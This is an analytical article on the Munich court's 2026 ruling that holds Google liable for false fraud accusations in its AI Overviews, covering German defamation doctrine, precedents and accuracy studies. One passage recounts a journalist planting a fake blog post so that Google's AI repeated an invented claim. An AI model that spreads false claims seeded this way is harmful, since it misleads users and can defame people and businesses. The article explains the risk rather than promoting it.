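# The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews: why disclaimers did not prevent liability

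## The case and the legal terms needed to follow it

On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court Munich I (Landgericht München I) ordered Google to stop repeating false and damaging statements about two Munich publishers. The statements appeared in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held that a reader's ability to check the linked sources does not free Google from liability. Google has said it will appeal.

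The written judgment, LG München I (2026), has the case number 26 O 869/26 and 92 numbered paragraphs, which German lawyers cite by the abbreviation Rn. (Randnummer, marginal number). Press accounts differ from the judgment on a few points, including the date, and the judgment is more reliable where they differ.

### The parties and the feature

The first claimant is a publishing house with 12 imprints. It sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The second claimant belongs to the first and publishes under the name GeraMond, mostly on technology and history. A screenshot in LG München I (2026) shows that one of the disputed overviews misspelled the name as "GeraMont". Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of regulation and court cases, has since repeated the misspelling, listing the dispute under "GeraMont Publishers".

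Google questioned whether the overviews concerned the two publishers, arguing that the text never named the first and named the second only in brackets. The court found that readers could recognise both publishers in one overview but only the first in the other (Rn. 29). The ban on one of the statements therefore protects only the first publisher.

The defendant runs the search engine at google.de but is a foreign company, so the court had to establish that it had jurisdiction. Under EU rules, a company that complains of an online attack on its reputation may sue in the member state where it has its centre of interests. Both publishers have their seat in Munich, where people could access the text. German law applied because the publishers asked for it, as the victim of a cross-border wrong may do when the harm occurs in Germany.

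A user who types a query into google.de gets a ranked list of links and, for some queries, a block of text headed "Übersicht mit KI" (overview with AI). The court described this block at Rn. 3. It is a running summary with small link symbols attached to individual passages. Clicking a symbol opens a box of search results that may serve as references for that passage, each with a link, a short preview of the page and sometimes a thumbnail. Clicking the icon of three stacked dots next to the overview opens another box, "Informationen zur Quelle" (information about the source), with more explanation.

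Nothing in that description is clearly a disclaimer, meaning a notice that AI output may be wrong and that readers should check it. Readers can learn from the heading that AI produced the text, but not how far to trust it. The box behind the three dots may have contained something closer to a warning, but the court referred to an exhibit instead of giving the wording.

### From the first overview to the headlines

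On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) produced an overview that linked the publishers to fraud and subscription traps. A second search on 26 January produced an overview with different wording but much the same meaning.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, demanding that it stop showing the text and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it showed the text again. This is the usual way to settle such a dispute out of court in Germany. They also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The lawyers then resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February another search produced an overview that, according to the publishers, matched the earlier ones in its main points. On 24 February, 22 days after the letter, Google emailed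 to ask for more information.

The overviews changed at some point before the judgment, though the court gives no date. The newer texts included a warning not to confuse the publishers' business with a dubious firm that came up in similar contexts. Google argued that this change had resolved the matter, but the court disagreed. It heard the parties on 23 April and gave judgment on 28 May.

For nearly two weeks, hardly anyone outside the case seems to have noticed the ruling. An early English report, The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), came out on 9 June. Stanciuc's *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026) followed on the technology site The Next Web on 10 June, and the news agencies picked up the story on 12 June.

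The agencies also got the date wrong. DPA's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) dates the ruling to "Friday", which would be 12 June. Connor (2026) gave the same day in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, written for the broadcaster DW partly from DPA's material. At Reuters, Foo (2026) put the ruling on a Thursday in *Google to appeal German court ruling assigning liability*, which a reader on 12 June would take to mean the day before. Neither date can be right, because The Decoder had already described the ruling on 9 June. Google announced its plan to appeal on 12 June, and the agencies probably confused the two events. 28 May was also a Thursday, which may explain the Reuters version. The updated Reuters story, Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), names no day for the ruling, and MediaPost's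 *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* correctly puts it in May.

### The legal terms

The publishers obtained an interim injunction (einstweilige Verfügung), a fast and provisional court order to stop doing something. For example, a court can quickly stop a man from felling a tree that may stand on his neighbour's land, and decide later who owns the tree. Because the procedure is fast, the applicant need not prove the facts fully, only make them plausible (glaubhaft machen), and a sworn declaration can be enough.

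Three passages show how light this standard was in practice. Google did not concede that the overviews had appeared, but the court accepted two emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a results page as sufficient evidence (Rn. 32). The publishers filed one sworn declaration that they had no ties to the dubious firms named in the overviews, and Google offered nothing specific to rebut it (Rn. 61). For several other accusations, the burden lay on Google from the start because, under German law, a speaker must make the truth of a factual claim plausible if the claim can seriously damage a reputation. Google offered customer reviews by unknown users, which the court found too weak (Rn. 80).

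The court's finding that these factual claims are untrue applies only to this proceeding. A full trial with witnesses could in principle reach a different conclusion about, for example, the publishers' customer service. A different conclusion about the supposed ties to other firms would be surprising, because none of the pages linked in the overview mentioned them.

Section 1004 of the German Civil Code originally gave property owners a claim against anyone who disturbed their property. Courts have long also applied it to attacks on reputation, which is why German lawyers call the person responsible for a defamatory statement a *Störer*, literally a disturber. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026), a post on an Oxford law blog, uses the English word "interferer".

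A direct interferer (unmittelbarer Störer) causes the harm by his own conduct. An indirect interferer (mittelbarer Störer) willingly contributes in some way to harm done by another person. Supporting or exploiting that person's act can be enough if he has the legal power to prevent it. For example, someone who sprays a slander on a wall is a direct interferer, while the owner of a noticeboard where a stranger pins the same slander is at most an indirect one.

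Fault is irrelevant to both, as the court noted at Rn. 31, but they differ in what must happen before a court will step in. A direct interferer has no right to a prior warning. An indirect interferer must first have breached a duty to check. For search engines, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), ruled in 2018 that this duty begins only once the operator has received specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer and that the publishers' complaints had not revealed such an obvious infringement. The Munich court classed Google as a direct interferer.

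The English translation of the judgment, Munich Regional Court I (2026), mistranslates indirect-interferer liability as "vicarious liability" in Google's argument. In English law, vicarious liability mainly concerns employers' liability for their employees' wrongs, and Google's argument did not concern employees.

Which of the two kinds of interferer a website operator is can depend on whether it has adopted the content (Zu-eigen-Machen, literally making something one's own). A café that leaves a guest book on the counter does not adopt what guests write in it, but it does adopt a guest's remark if it prints that remark on the menu as its own recommendation. The court took its definition from the Federal Court of Justice: a website operator adopts third-party content when it has visibly taken responsibility for it, judged by how a reasonable average user would see the whole presentation.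 The Federal Court of Justice added that judges should be slow to assume that an operator has done this.

The term "adoption" fits the Munich case a little awkwardly, because a statement can be adopted only if someone else made it first. Vetrugno uses the term for the court's whole theory of liability, but the judges mostly reasoned more directly that the overview was a new statement and that it was Google's. They expressly found an adoption only at Rn. 81, for accusations that may have come from customer reviews. Google is a direct interferer on either reasoning.

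The court found that the overviews violated the publishers' corporate personality right (Unternehmenspersönlichkeitsrecht), which protects a company against unlawful damage to its reputation. For example, a restaurant company can go to court over a false report of rats in its kitchen. German constitutional law primarily protects the personality of human beings, but courts extend part of that protection to companies, especially where a statement affects their standing as an employer or as a business (Rn. 49).

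The right has no fixed scope, so judges weigh it against the speaker's freedom of expression in each case. The outcome depends largely on whether the statement is one of fact or of opinion. A company must normally tolerate true statements of fact, even very damaging ones, but not untrue ones. Opinions cannot be true or false and receive more protection, but less if they rest on facts that turn out to be wrong. The publishers could not rely on EU data protection law, which gives individuals a right to have false data about them erased, because it covers only natural persons.

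### What kind of ruling this is

Larger German civil cases begin in a regional court, and smaller ones in a local court (Amtsgericht). The higher regional courts rank above the regional courts, and the Federal Court of Justice ranks above both. Munich has two regional courts, which is why this one has "I" in its name. Three judges of its 26th civil chamber decided the case. According to DPA, that chamber specialises in press and defamation law.

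The ruling binds only Google and the two publishers. German law does not oblige other regional courts, or even other chambers of the same court, to follow it. Other judges may still find the reasoning persuasive, and the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, Germany's best-known legal weekly, has printed the judgment. The order covers one company and one set of statements, so the summary at the head of Connor's report goes too far when it says the judges made "tech giants" responsible for AI answers in general. The published judgment can be misread in the same way because it opens with two general propositions about the liability of search engine operators. Both are marked "redaktioneller Leitsatz" (editorial headnote), which means that editors wrote them, not the judges.

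The word "final" can also be confusing. The English translation renders the document's German title, "Endurteil", as "Final Judgment", while Google and several news reports describe the decision as not yet final. Both are correct, because an Endurteil ends the case in the court that issues it, but a higher court can still overturn it on appeal. The publishers did not have to wait for the outcome of any appeal, since an injunction of this kind is enforceable at once (Rn. 92).

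The publishers brought a claim to stop statements (Unterlassung), not a claim for damages. They asked for no compensation and received none, apart from a share of their legal costs. An order to stop is meant to prevent future statements, so it requires an unlawful statement and a risk that the defendant will repeat it. For damages under the German Civil Code, the publishers would also have had to show that Google acted at least negligently and that they lost money as a result. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Google had been careless in building or running AI Overviews, or whether the publishers had lost any customers. It imposed a duty to stop, which the German verb haften covers even when there is no duty to pay. English readers may therefore misunderstand a headline that calls Google "liable" as meaning that it must pay damages.

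## How the overview came to accuse the wrong companies

### From a query to a summary

An ordinary search engine finds pages and ranks them. For an AI Overview, Google adds a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words are likely to follow others. The model writes a new text from some of those pages.

Four days after the Munich ruling, the Regional Court Berlin II gave a neutral description of this process in a trademark dispute about imitation perfumes (LG Berlin II (2026), Rn. 8). The model calculates sequences of words that will probably suit the query and that follow the system's instructions for summarising web pages. It draws on information from other people's websites and writes a new text for every query, so the same query may produce different answers.

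Google explains the retrieval step in a guide for website owners. Google's ranking systems fetch pages from the search index, and the model builds the answer from specific information in those pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The model may also write extra queries and run them alongside the user's, a technique called query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra queries might cover the best herbicides or ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

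An overview can draw on pages that a search for the user's own words would not have brought up. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared the links in thousands of overviews with the ordinary results for the same searches. Nearly 30% of the websites linked in the overviews did not appear on the first page of results.

It is harder to say how the links get there. Outsiders cannot check whether a link leads to the page from which the model took the passage, though readers will probably assume it does. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the system first writes the text and then looks for pages that match it, but the paper's data could not settle the question.

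Google has said that grounding keeps errors down. It wrote in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" in the way other language-model products might, because it designed them to show only information that good web results support. Google also acknowledged several weak points. Uncommon searches can run into what it calls data voids, where the web holds little reliable information and poor material may surface instead. The wording of a query can also change the answer. In Google's example, which concerns its chat-like AI Mode, asking why an iguana is a good pet may produce a different answer from asking why it isn't one.

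The model can misstate what a page says even when it has found the right one. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a search for the year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview said there was no record of his induction, yet it linked to the organisation's own site, which listed him as an inductee.

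### What happened in the Munich case

Google itself suggested part of the search. When a user typed the name of the publishers' shop, Verlagshaus24, the autocomplete function offered to add the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) (Rn. 22, 32 of LG München I). Google did not dispute this. The judgment does not explain why autocomplete offered that word. One guess is that people had searched for the two terms together before, since autocomplete works from what other users have typed.

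Accepting the suggested search term produced a query made up of a name and a noun, not a question. Both overviews still opened with "Ja" (yes), as if confirming a suspicion. According to the first, the business "is known for" dubious practices, and according to the second, there were indications of scams in connection with Verlagshaus24. Each overview then listed features of the supposed scam and ended with advice for victims under a heading such as "Was Sie tun sollten" (what you should do) (Rn. 34).

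Both overviews listed first among their sources a law firm's article whose title began "Vorsicht vor" (beware of). The article was about a different business and did not mention the publishers (Rn. 35). The second overview stated that Verlagshaus24 relied on phone calls that had never taken place, or sent unexpected bills after such calls for "Firmeneinträge" (business listings) and "Premium Gold" packages. These would be unusual products for Verlagshaus24, which sells books and magazines, and the court found that the accusation evidently came from the law firm's article (Rn. 76).

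Both overviews presented the supposed ties to the dubious firms as little more than a list of names in brackets, and the linked pages offered no source for those ties (Rn. 67). The court gave great legal weight to the missing source.

The court accepted that some of the other accusations might have come from individual customer reviews, for example that the publishers did not unlock digital content after payment or could not be reached by phone (Rn. 80). Google had submitted reviews and forum posts in which people complained about subscriptions they had paid for but not received, unjustified payment reminders and poor customer service (Rn. 16). The reviews did not support the claim about subscription traps, however. Customers were unhappy with how the publishers handled their subscriptions, but they did not report having taken one out unknowingly (Rn. 72).

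The judgment does not establish the technical cause of the mix-up, and the court did not need to know it. The most plausible inference is that the word "Betrugsmasche" steered the search towards pages about scams. Since there was probably little or nothing on the web about a scam by Verlagshaus24, the system retrieved a warning about someone else, along with ordinary complaints about the shop. The model then combined the two into one text about one company.

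The later overviews fit this explanation because they warned against confusing the two businesses (Rn. 5), which the earlier ones had failed to distinguish. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning (Rn. 17) and, as far as the judgment records, did not elaborate.

Similar company names are an obvious possible cause of the error, but the published judgment blacks out the other firms' names, so readers cannot judge how similar they are. The model may also have picked up the supposed connection from its training data, or from a page that the overview did not link to. It is also unclear whether the leading query was necessary for the error, because the judgment does not record what a search for the shop's name alone would have produced.

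### The study behind the 91% figure

The best-known statistic about AI Overviews, that they are right about 91% of the time, comes from a test that the New York Times commissioned from the AI start-up Oumi and reported in April 2026. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3. According to The Star, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

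Oumi describes the method in a blog post. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Oumi's software entered each question into Google, captured the overview and collected the passages it linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the one in SimpleQA. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, then checked every claim in the overview against the linked passages. People checked a small sample of these verdicts by hand. For the 25 overviews in the sample with correct answers, they put the model's false positive rate at 0% and its false negative rate at about 3%.

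"Accurate" has a narrow meaning here. It covers only the answer to the question and ignores any further facts in the overview. The results for support, which cover every claim, are much worse:

- The linked passages supported only 67% of claims.
- Only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported.
- Among correct answers, the share without full support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February.

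The headline of the blog post calls 50% of overviews untrustworthy, although by Oumi's own definition the figure would be 61%.

These results may be somewhat too harsh on Google. Oumi compared the claims only with the passages that the links highlighted, so a claim could fail even if it had support elsewhere on the same page. Oumi also left out any overview with a link that did not point to a passage it could find, so it assessed fewer than 4,326 overviews. The post does not give the exact number.

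*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) gives the fullest account of Google's three objections. A Google spokesperson complained that the study used one AI to grade another, that SimpleQA is full of errors, and that its questions do not reflect what people search for.

The objection to AI grading is fair in principle, but checking thousands of answers by hand is impractical. Oumi points out that Google also uses models as graders. SimpleQA does contain errors, and Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two versions. A gap that small could matter for a figure like 91%, but it could not explain why a third of claims lacked support.

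The complaint that the questions are unrepresentative has more force. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz it was "somewhat valid". OpenAI kept only questions that had made at least one of its older models hallucinate, so SimpleQA is harder than everyday searching. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that the test was meant for models without internet access, and that Oumi did not check whether users would have done better with ordinary search results. But the questions are unusually easy in another respect, because each has a single undisputed answer that does not change and that somebody has already found on the web.

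The Times also used the result to estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. If all of Google's five trillion searches a year produced an overview, a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. But only 13.7% of searches produced one in Xu and colleagues' sample, which would lower the estimate to about seven million. That figure still assumes that overviews fail on everyday searches as often as on SimpleQA.

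### Other measurements

Two academic studies from 2026 used different questions and got very different results.

| Study | Searches | Period | Claims supported by the linked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | 4,326 short factual questions | October 2025 and February 2026 | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending US searches | March and April 2026 | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions | September 2026 | about 57% |

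Xu and colleagues obtained 7,583 overviews and had a language model split them into about 98,000 claims. The model then compared each claim with the full text of the linked pages. For 7.0% of claims, none of the pages contained the information. The supposed ties between the Munich publishers and the dubious firms would belong in this group. For another 2.7%, a linked page contradicted the claim, and for 1.4% the pages contradicted each other. The researchers could not read linked social media posts. If those posts had supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the total share of doubtful claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

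Agnoli and colleagues used a public version of HallOumi to check claims, and it was stricter than human graders. It accepted 47.1% of the claims that had links and could be checked, which the researchers corrected to 56.7%, with a margin of more than ten percentage points either way. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no link. The study also compared the overviews with criteria physicians had written for each question. Where the physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews contained one.

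Overviews with well-supported claims were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria than the others, and those without links did about as well as those with them. An overview can accurately repeat a false claim from its source, or make a true claim but link to a page that doesn't support it, so accuracy and source support need to be measured separately.

The two studies differ most on health. Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of claims in health overviews, their best category, but they had only 74 of these overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used long, often complicated questions that OpenAI had collected to test medical advice. The graders also differed, but the gap suggests that the choice of questions can matter more than anything else in such a study.

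### Why averages say little about small companies

None of these samples resembles a search that pairs a medium-sized publisher's name with the word "scam". SimpleQA consists of questions with settled answers. Trending searches are popular by definition, and Xu and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for rare searches. A search about a small company is much more likely to fall into one of Google's data voids.

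A single blog post can be enough to make Google repeat a false claim, as a stunt recounted in The Star shows. The BBC podcast host Thomas Germain published a post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he placed first among technology journalists. A day later, Google named him as the leading hot-dog eater in the profession. Google responded that most examples of this kind involve searches people would not actually do. That answer would not have helped the Munich publishers, since Google's own autocomplete had suggested the search.

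Rare searches also barely affect average accuracy. Suppose one overview in 10,000 concerns the honesty of a small company, and half of these are wrong. If Google corrected all the wrong ones, its overall accuracy would rise by 0.005 percentage points. A study of a few thousand overviews could not detect the difference.

Errors about a company do not occur at random. The three overviews that the publishers recorded over three weeks made much the same accusations. As long as the same misleading page ranks highly for the same query, a newly written overview is likely to repeat the mistake. An accuracy rate of 91% therefore does not mean that a customer who looks up the company has a 9% chance of reading something false. For the search that the publishers recorded, the chance may have been close to 100% for weeks, although three searches are too few to show it.

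An accuracy rate also counts every mistake equally. In Oumi's test, the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum counted as one error, and so would a false accusation of fraud have. None of the three studies measured how often overviews falsely accuse companies of fraud, so it is unknown whether the Munich publishers were very unlucky or merely among the first to sue.

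## Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

Google's liability depended on whether the overview was its own statement. If Google had only passed on what other websites had written, it was at most an indirect interferer and could rely on the lenient rules for search engines. It was doubtful whether those rules applied if the statement was Google's own.

### The test for a website's own content

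The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) treats content as a website operator's own if the operator made it or adopted it from someone else. The Munich court began with adoption. It repeated the BGH's test, under which an operator adopts content by visibly taking responsibility for it, and the BGH's advice that courts should be cautious about finding adoption (Rn. 31). A search engine that merely helps users find other people's pages through links does not adopt their content.

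The BGH's *Störerhaftung des Betreibers eines Bewertungsportals* (2017) shows how a website operator can adopt a user's statement as its own. A patient had written on a hospital review website that a routine nose operation at a private clinic led to sepsis and nearly ended in death. When the clinic complained, the operator changed the review without asking the patient. It inserted the words "because of my particular constitution", deleted a remark that the authorities had seized files, and told the clinic that it saw no need for further changes. The BGH held that the operator had adopted the criticism by deciding alone what to alter and what to keep. The lack of a disclaimer would not have been enough on its own to establish adoption.

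The advice to be cautious did little to help Google, because it applies only to third-party content, and the Munich court mostly treated the overviews as Google's own statements (Rn. 33). The court based this mainly on the text and how it was generated, not on the impression it made on an average user.

### The court's reasons

Unlike a list of links, the overviews summarized and evaluated the search results in their own words and order (Rn. 34). The opening "Ja" ("Yes") by itself went beyond presenting links, and none of the linked pages had the same structure. The court concluded that the AI had processed the search results independently and that Google had thereby made statements that went beyond them.

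The court held Google responsible for what the AI had written because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the feature and the algorithms behind it (Rn. 34).

The court pointed above all ("vor allem") to claims in the overviews that none of the linked pages made, namely the supposed ties to dubious firms and the frequent changes of name (Rn. 35). It added that a plain list of search results would hardly have included the law firm's article, and certainly not as the first source, because the article did not mention the publishers. This last point is weaker than the rest, because search engines often return pages that match only part of a query, and an article warning of a scam matches the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) quite well.

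The court concluded that Google was responsible for the statement as the provider of the AI, "also" within the meaning of Article 3(3) of the EU's AI Act (Rn. 36), although it had already held that the Act did not govern the publishers' claim (Rn. 26). The argument would be the same without this reference, because the Act defines providers in order to give them duties and does not settle who is making a statement when an AI system produces text. The marketing news site PPC Land finds it notable that the court used a concept from the Act to establish responsibility under German civil law, but that probably makes too much of the reference.

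### The 2018 judgment on search results

Both sides cited two earlier BGH judgments about Google. In BGH (2018), two people sued Google after finding harsh insults on several websites in connection with their alleged role in an internet forum. They wanted Google to stop linking to the pages, filter out similar results, identify who wrote the insults and pay compensation. Google had asked for the pages' addresses and removed some of the links. A regional court ordered it to stop showing certain others, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne dismissed the whole claim, and the BGH upheld that decision.

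The BGH reasoned that other people had put the insults online and that Google's programs had only searched the web and indexed it automatically. Including a page in an index does not mean adopting what is on it. Google could therefore be an indirect interferer at most, and the BGH set its duties lower than those of a platform that hosts users' posts. People cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, so courts should not impose duties that threaten their existence. A search engine operator also has no legal relationship with the people who wrote the pages it finds, so it cannot easily ask for their side of the story. If the duties were too strict, the operator might remove lawful pages to avoid trouble, and removing a link hides a whole article instead of one unlawful sentence. According to *German appeals court says Google doesn't have to check links* (2018), presiding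 judge Gregor Galke said that a duty to check every link would paralyse the service.

This is the source of the rule that a search engine need act only after specific notice of an obvious violation. The insults had some connection to the dispute about the forum, so they were not obviously unlawful. The BGH's examples of obvious violations include child pornography, calls for violence and clear cases of mistaken identity. The Munich publishers could have argued that this was a case of mistaken identity, although Google maintained that it could not know whether they had ties to the other firms.

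The Munich court did not think the reasons for the rule applied to AI Overviews. Google cannot readily judge what others have written on their websites, but it can compare its own text with the pages it is based on, automatically if necessary (Rn. 39). Many users may find overviews convenient, but the court did not consider them essential for using the internet, because the links already make the volume of data manageable (Rn. 40). Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines at all, but it gave the court nothing to support this (Rn. 44).

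Vetrugno puts great weight on this part of the judgment and argues that the privilege no longer applies once the feature stops being indispensable. The German law firm TCI Law, in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, finds the result surprising at first but agrees with the court here, because Google ran a very successful search engine for more than two decades without overviews. Both are right about the 2018 judgment. But autocomplete isn't indispensable either, and the BGH still required Google to act only after it received a complaint.

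### The 2013 judgment on autocomplete

The claimants in the BGH's *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013) were a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics through network marketing, and its founder, whom the judgment calls R.S. In May 2010, R.S. noticed that Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud) to searches for his name. He said that he had nothing to do with either and that no search result connected him with them.

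The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had dismissed the claim. In its view, users would understand only that other people had searched for these combinations, or that the words appeared together somewhere on the web. Since that was true, R.S. had to accept it. The BGH thought that people use a search engine because it produces relevant results, so they take "R.S. fraud" to mean that there is a real connection between the man and fraud. Neither court relied on a survey of users, and the Cologne judges had refused to commission one because they counted themselves among the average users. The courts' disagreement is some reason to be wary of confident claims about what the average user thinks.

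The BGH then attributed the suggestions directly to Google because Google's program, not a third party, had analysed what users typed and put the words together. It called the suggestions Google's "own" content and refused to apply the exemption for storing other people's information.

This did not make Google liable for every false suggestion. The BGH said that developing and using the software was a lawful business activity and that Google had not designed it to defame anyone. Damaging combinations arose only when users typed certain things, so Google could be at fault only for failing to take adequate precautions. Requiring Google to check all suggestions in advance would make the function impossible or unreasonably difficult to offer, so it had a duty to check only once it knew of a violation. The BGH sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had breached that duty. WILMap's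 *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in a Stanford database on the liability of internet companies, describes Google as a creator of content whose liability is limited.

This is the most awkward precedent for the Munich court because it treated a statement as Google's own but did not require Google to act until it heard of a violation. Calling the overview Google's own statement therefore does not settle the case. Vetrugno contrasts authorship with retrieval, and MediaLaws' *The Munich Ruling on Google AI Overviews* asks whether Google has changed from a neutral messenger into an author. Neither contrast covers Google's position in 2013, as an author that could wait for a complaint before acting.

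The Munich court reasoned that an overview goes well beyond autocomplete. The publishers were complaining about a new statement, not about the suggested word "Betrugsmasche" or individual search results. The system had weighed and evaluated the results to produce that statement, which gave users an answer rather than a question (Rn. 42).

This argument clearly has some merit. A user who sees "R.S. fraud" may suspect R.S. but still has to find out what he is supposed to have done. The Munich overviews gave the answer "yes", a description of the supposed scam and advice for its victims. But this mainly shows that an overview can do more damage. In 2013 the BGH found the meaning of the suggestions definite enough to violate R.S.'s rights. It limited Google's liability because of how the suggestions came about and how hard it was to check them all in advance, not because they were vague.

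The Munich court drew a better distinction, mainly in response to the 2018 judgment. Google can check an overview against the pages its system has already retrieved, but it has no particular page against which to check an autocomplete suggestion, which comes from the habits of many users. It is less certain that this difference is enough to do without a notice rule. The court did not rest its decision on this point alone, since it added that the publishers had given notice in any case.

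### Which reason carries the result

The words "above all" suggest that the unsupported claims mattered most, and the rest of the reasoning fits this. Google had argued that the links show readers an overview is based on other people's content, for which Google takes no responsibility. The court first replied that these overviews were not based only on other people's content, citing the supposed ties as an example (Rn. 43). It then addressed Google's point that users can check.

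This reason is also the hardest to attack. If no website claimed that the publishers had ties to a dubious firm, the claim cannot be attributed to a third party. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google told The Decoder overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". That defence fails here because the linked pages contained no information about the supposed ties. The publishers also could not have sued the owners of those pages, who had never made the accusation. The court used this gap in protection as an argument (Rn. 46), and PPC Land counts it among the three main grounds of the judgment.

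The argument from wording and structure applies much more widely. It would make practically every overview Google's statement, because every overview has its own wording and most have some structure of their own. The editors' headnotes to the published judgment similarly describe AI overviews in general as the operator's own content, but the court itself made its finding about the overviews in dispute (Rn. 30, 33).

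If the ruling depends on missing sources, it mainly concerns claims that appear on none of the linked pages, which were a small minority in Xu and colleagues' sample. But it concerns nearly every claim in an overview if new wording is enough to make the overview Google's own statement.

Supporters of the ruling tend to treat the two arguments as one. Daniel Rijo, who works in advertising at Havas Media Germany, called the judgment compelling in a LinkedIn post that PPC Land quotes. He argued that a company cannot claim to be a neutral host when it synthesises other people's content and adds some hallucinations to produce its own answer. That describes the Munich case well, but it doesn't address what should happen when the company synthesises content and adds nothing. German courts also haven't settled the broader question of whether an overview is Google's own statement, as LG Berlin II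 took a contrary view four days after the Munich ruling.

### A faithful summary of a false page

Suppose a local blog wrongly reports that inspectors have closed a bakery because of mice. Someone searches for the bakery, and the overview states that inspectors closed it because of mice and links to the blog. The overview is false, but it matches its source. Has Google made the statement?

The court comes closest to addressing this question at Rn. 81, where it discusses accusations that may have come from customer reviews, such as the claim that the publishers did not unlock digital content after payment. Google argued that it had only made other people's statements available. The court replied that Google had adopted those statements, at least where it had used them to write statements that the reviews did not contain in that exact form and wording.

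Read broadly, this means rewording a source is enough to make the result Google's own statement. The overview about the bakery would then be Google's statement unless it reproduced the blog's sentence, and quoting would be much safer for Google than summarising. It would be strange if liability depended so heavily on a change of words that leaves the meaning intact.

On a narrower reading, Google adopted the complaints because the Munich overviews generalised them and gave them a new and worse meaning. The overview about the bakery did neither. For example, a customer might complain of having paid for a magazine and being unable to open it. An overview that lists "does not unlock paid content" among the features of a supposed scam turns that one bad experience into an accusation of a general and dishonest practice.

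The narrower reading fits better with the BGH's call for caution, which the Munich court did not mention at Rn. 81. The hospital review case gives both readings some support. The operator there changed only a few words, whereas Google's system may change nearly all of them, and, like the operator, it decides what to keep without asking the author. But the operator had examined the clinic's complaint and told the clinic that most of the review was correct. The BGH treats such a check as a sign that an operator has taken responsibility for the content. In Munich, Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the accusations in any way (Rn. 80). An unchecked summary is weaker evidence of adoption than an edited review, although it would be odd to reward Google for not checking.

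Some of the court's other arguments are also unpersuasive when the summary is faithful. The bakery can sue the blogger, so it is not left without legal protection. And the check the court had in mind, comparing the overview with the blog, would not catch the error because the two agree.

The Munich court did not have to decide such a case. If another court followed its reasoning, an overview that stated the closure as fact would probably count as Google's statement, because it would be in Google's words and show no other author. An overview that began "According to a local blog" would be more likely to count as the blogger's.

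### Control over an algorithm and control over a sentence

The court moved quickly from Google's influence over its algorithms to its responsibility for their results. Google chooses the model, gives it instructions and decides which searches produce an overview, but it does not choose the individual sentences. Very probably no one at Google read the accusations against the publishers before users did.

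Only Google could influence the algorithms, but it could not reliably stop them from producing a particular sentence. Google said that it no longer showed the disputed texts. The court replied that there was still a risk of repetition because, even on Google's own account, nobody could be sure that the algorithms would not produce the same statements again (Rn. 83).

This is less of a problem for an order to stop, because such an order does not require fault. If a factory's machine throws sparks onto a neighbour's roof, the owner cannot object that nobody intended it. The owner runs the machine and can adjust it or switch it off, so the owner is the right person to receive the order. Google is in much the same position with AI Overviews.

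Google's control over its algorithms explains why the order is directed at Google, but not how much Google must do before anyone complains. The BGH treated these questions separately in its 2013 autocomplete ruling. It attributed the suggestions to Google because Google's program produced them, but limited Google's duties because Google could not reasonably check everything. The Munich court's stricter approach is therefore justified only if Google can also feasibly compare overviews with their sources.

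The studies of AI Overviews suggest that automatically checking claims against their sources is feasible but imperfect. Xu and colleagues' automated comparison shows that the number of claims is not an obstacle in itself. But the software that Agnoli and colleagues used was stricter than human graders, and a check that strict would have blocked many claims that the sources supported.

TCI Law worries about a similar effect. It asks how Google is supposed to prevent false statements without prior notice, and suggests that the safest legal course would be to stop the AI from saying anything negative about companies or people. A user who asked whether a suspicious email was a phishing attempt would then get no help. The court's reasoning does not require this, because a warning that names the right company and has a source to support it would hold up when compared with that source. TCI Law also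 notes that the disputed statements disappeared after the publishers' letter, and infers that Google was apparently able to do something about them. If so, Google can correct an overview after a complaint, but that is little evidence that it could have prevented the error.

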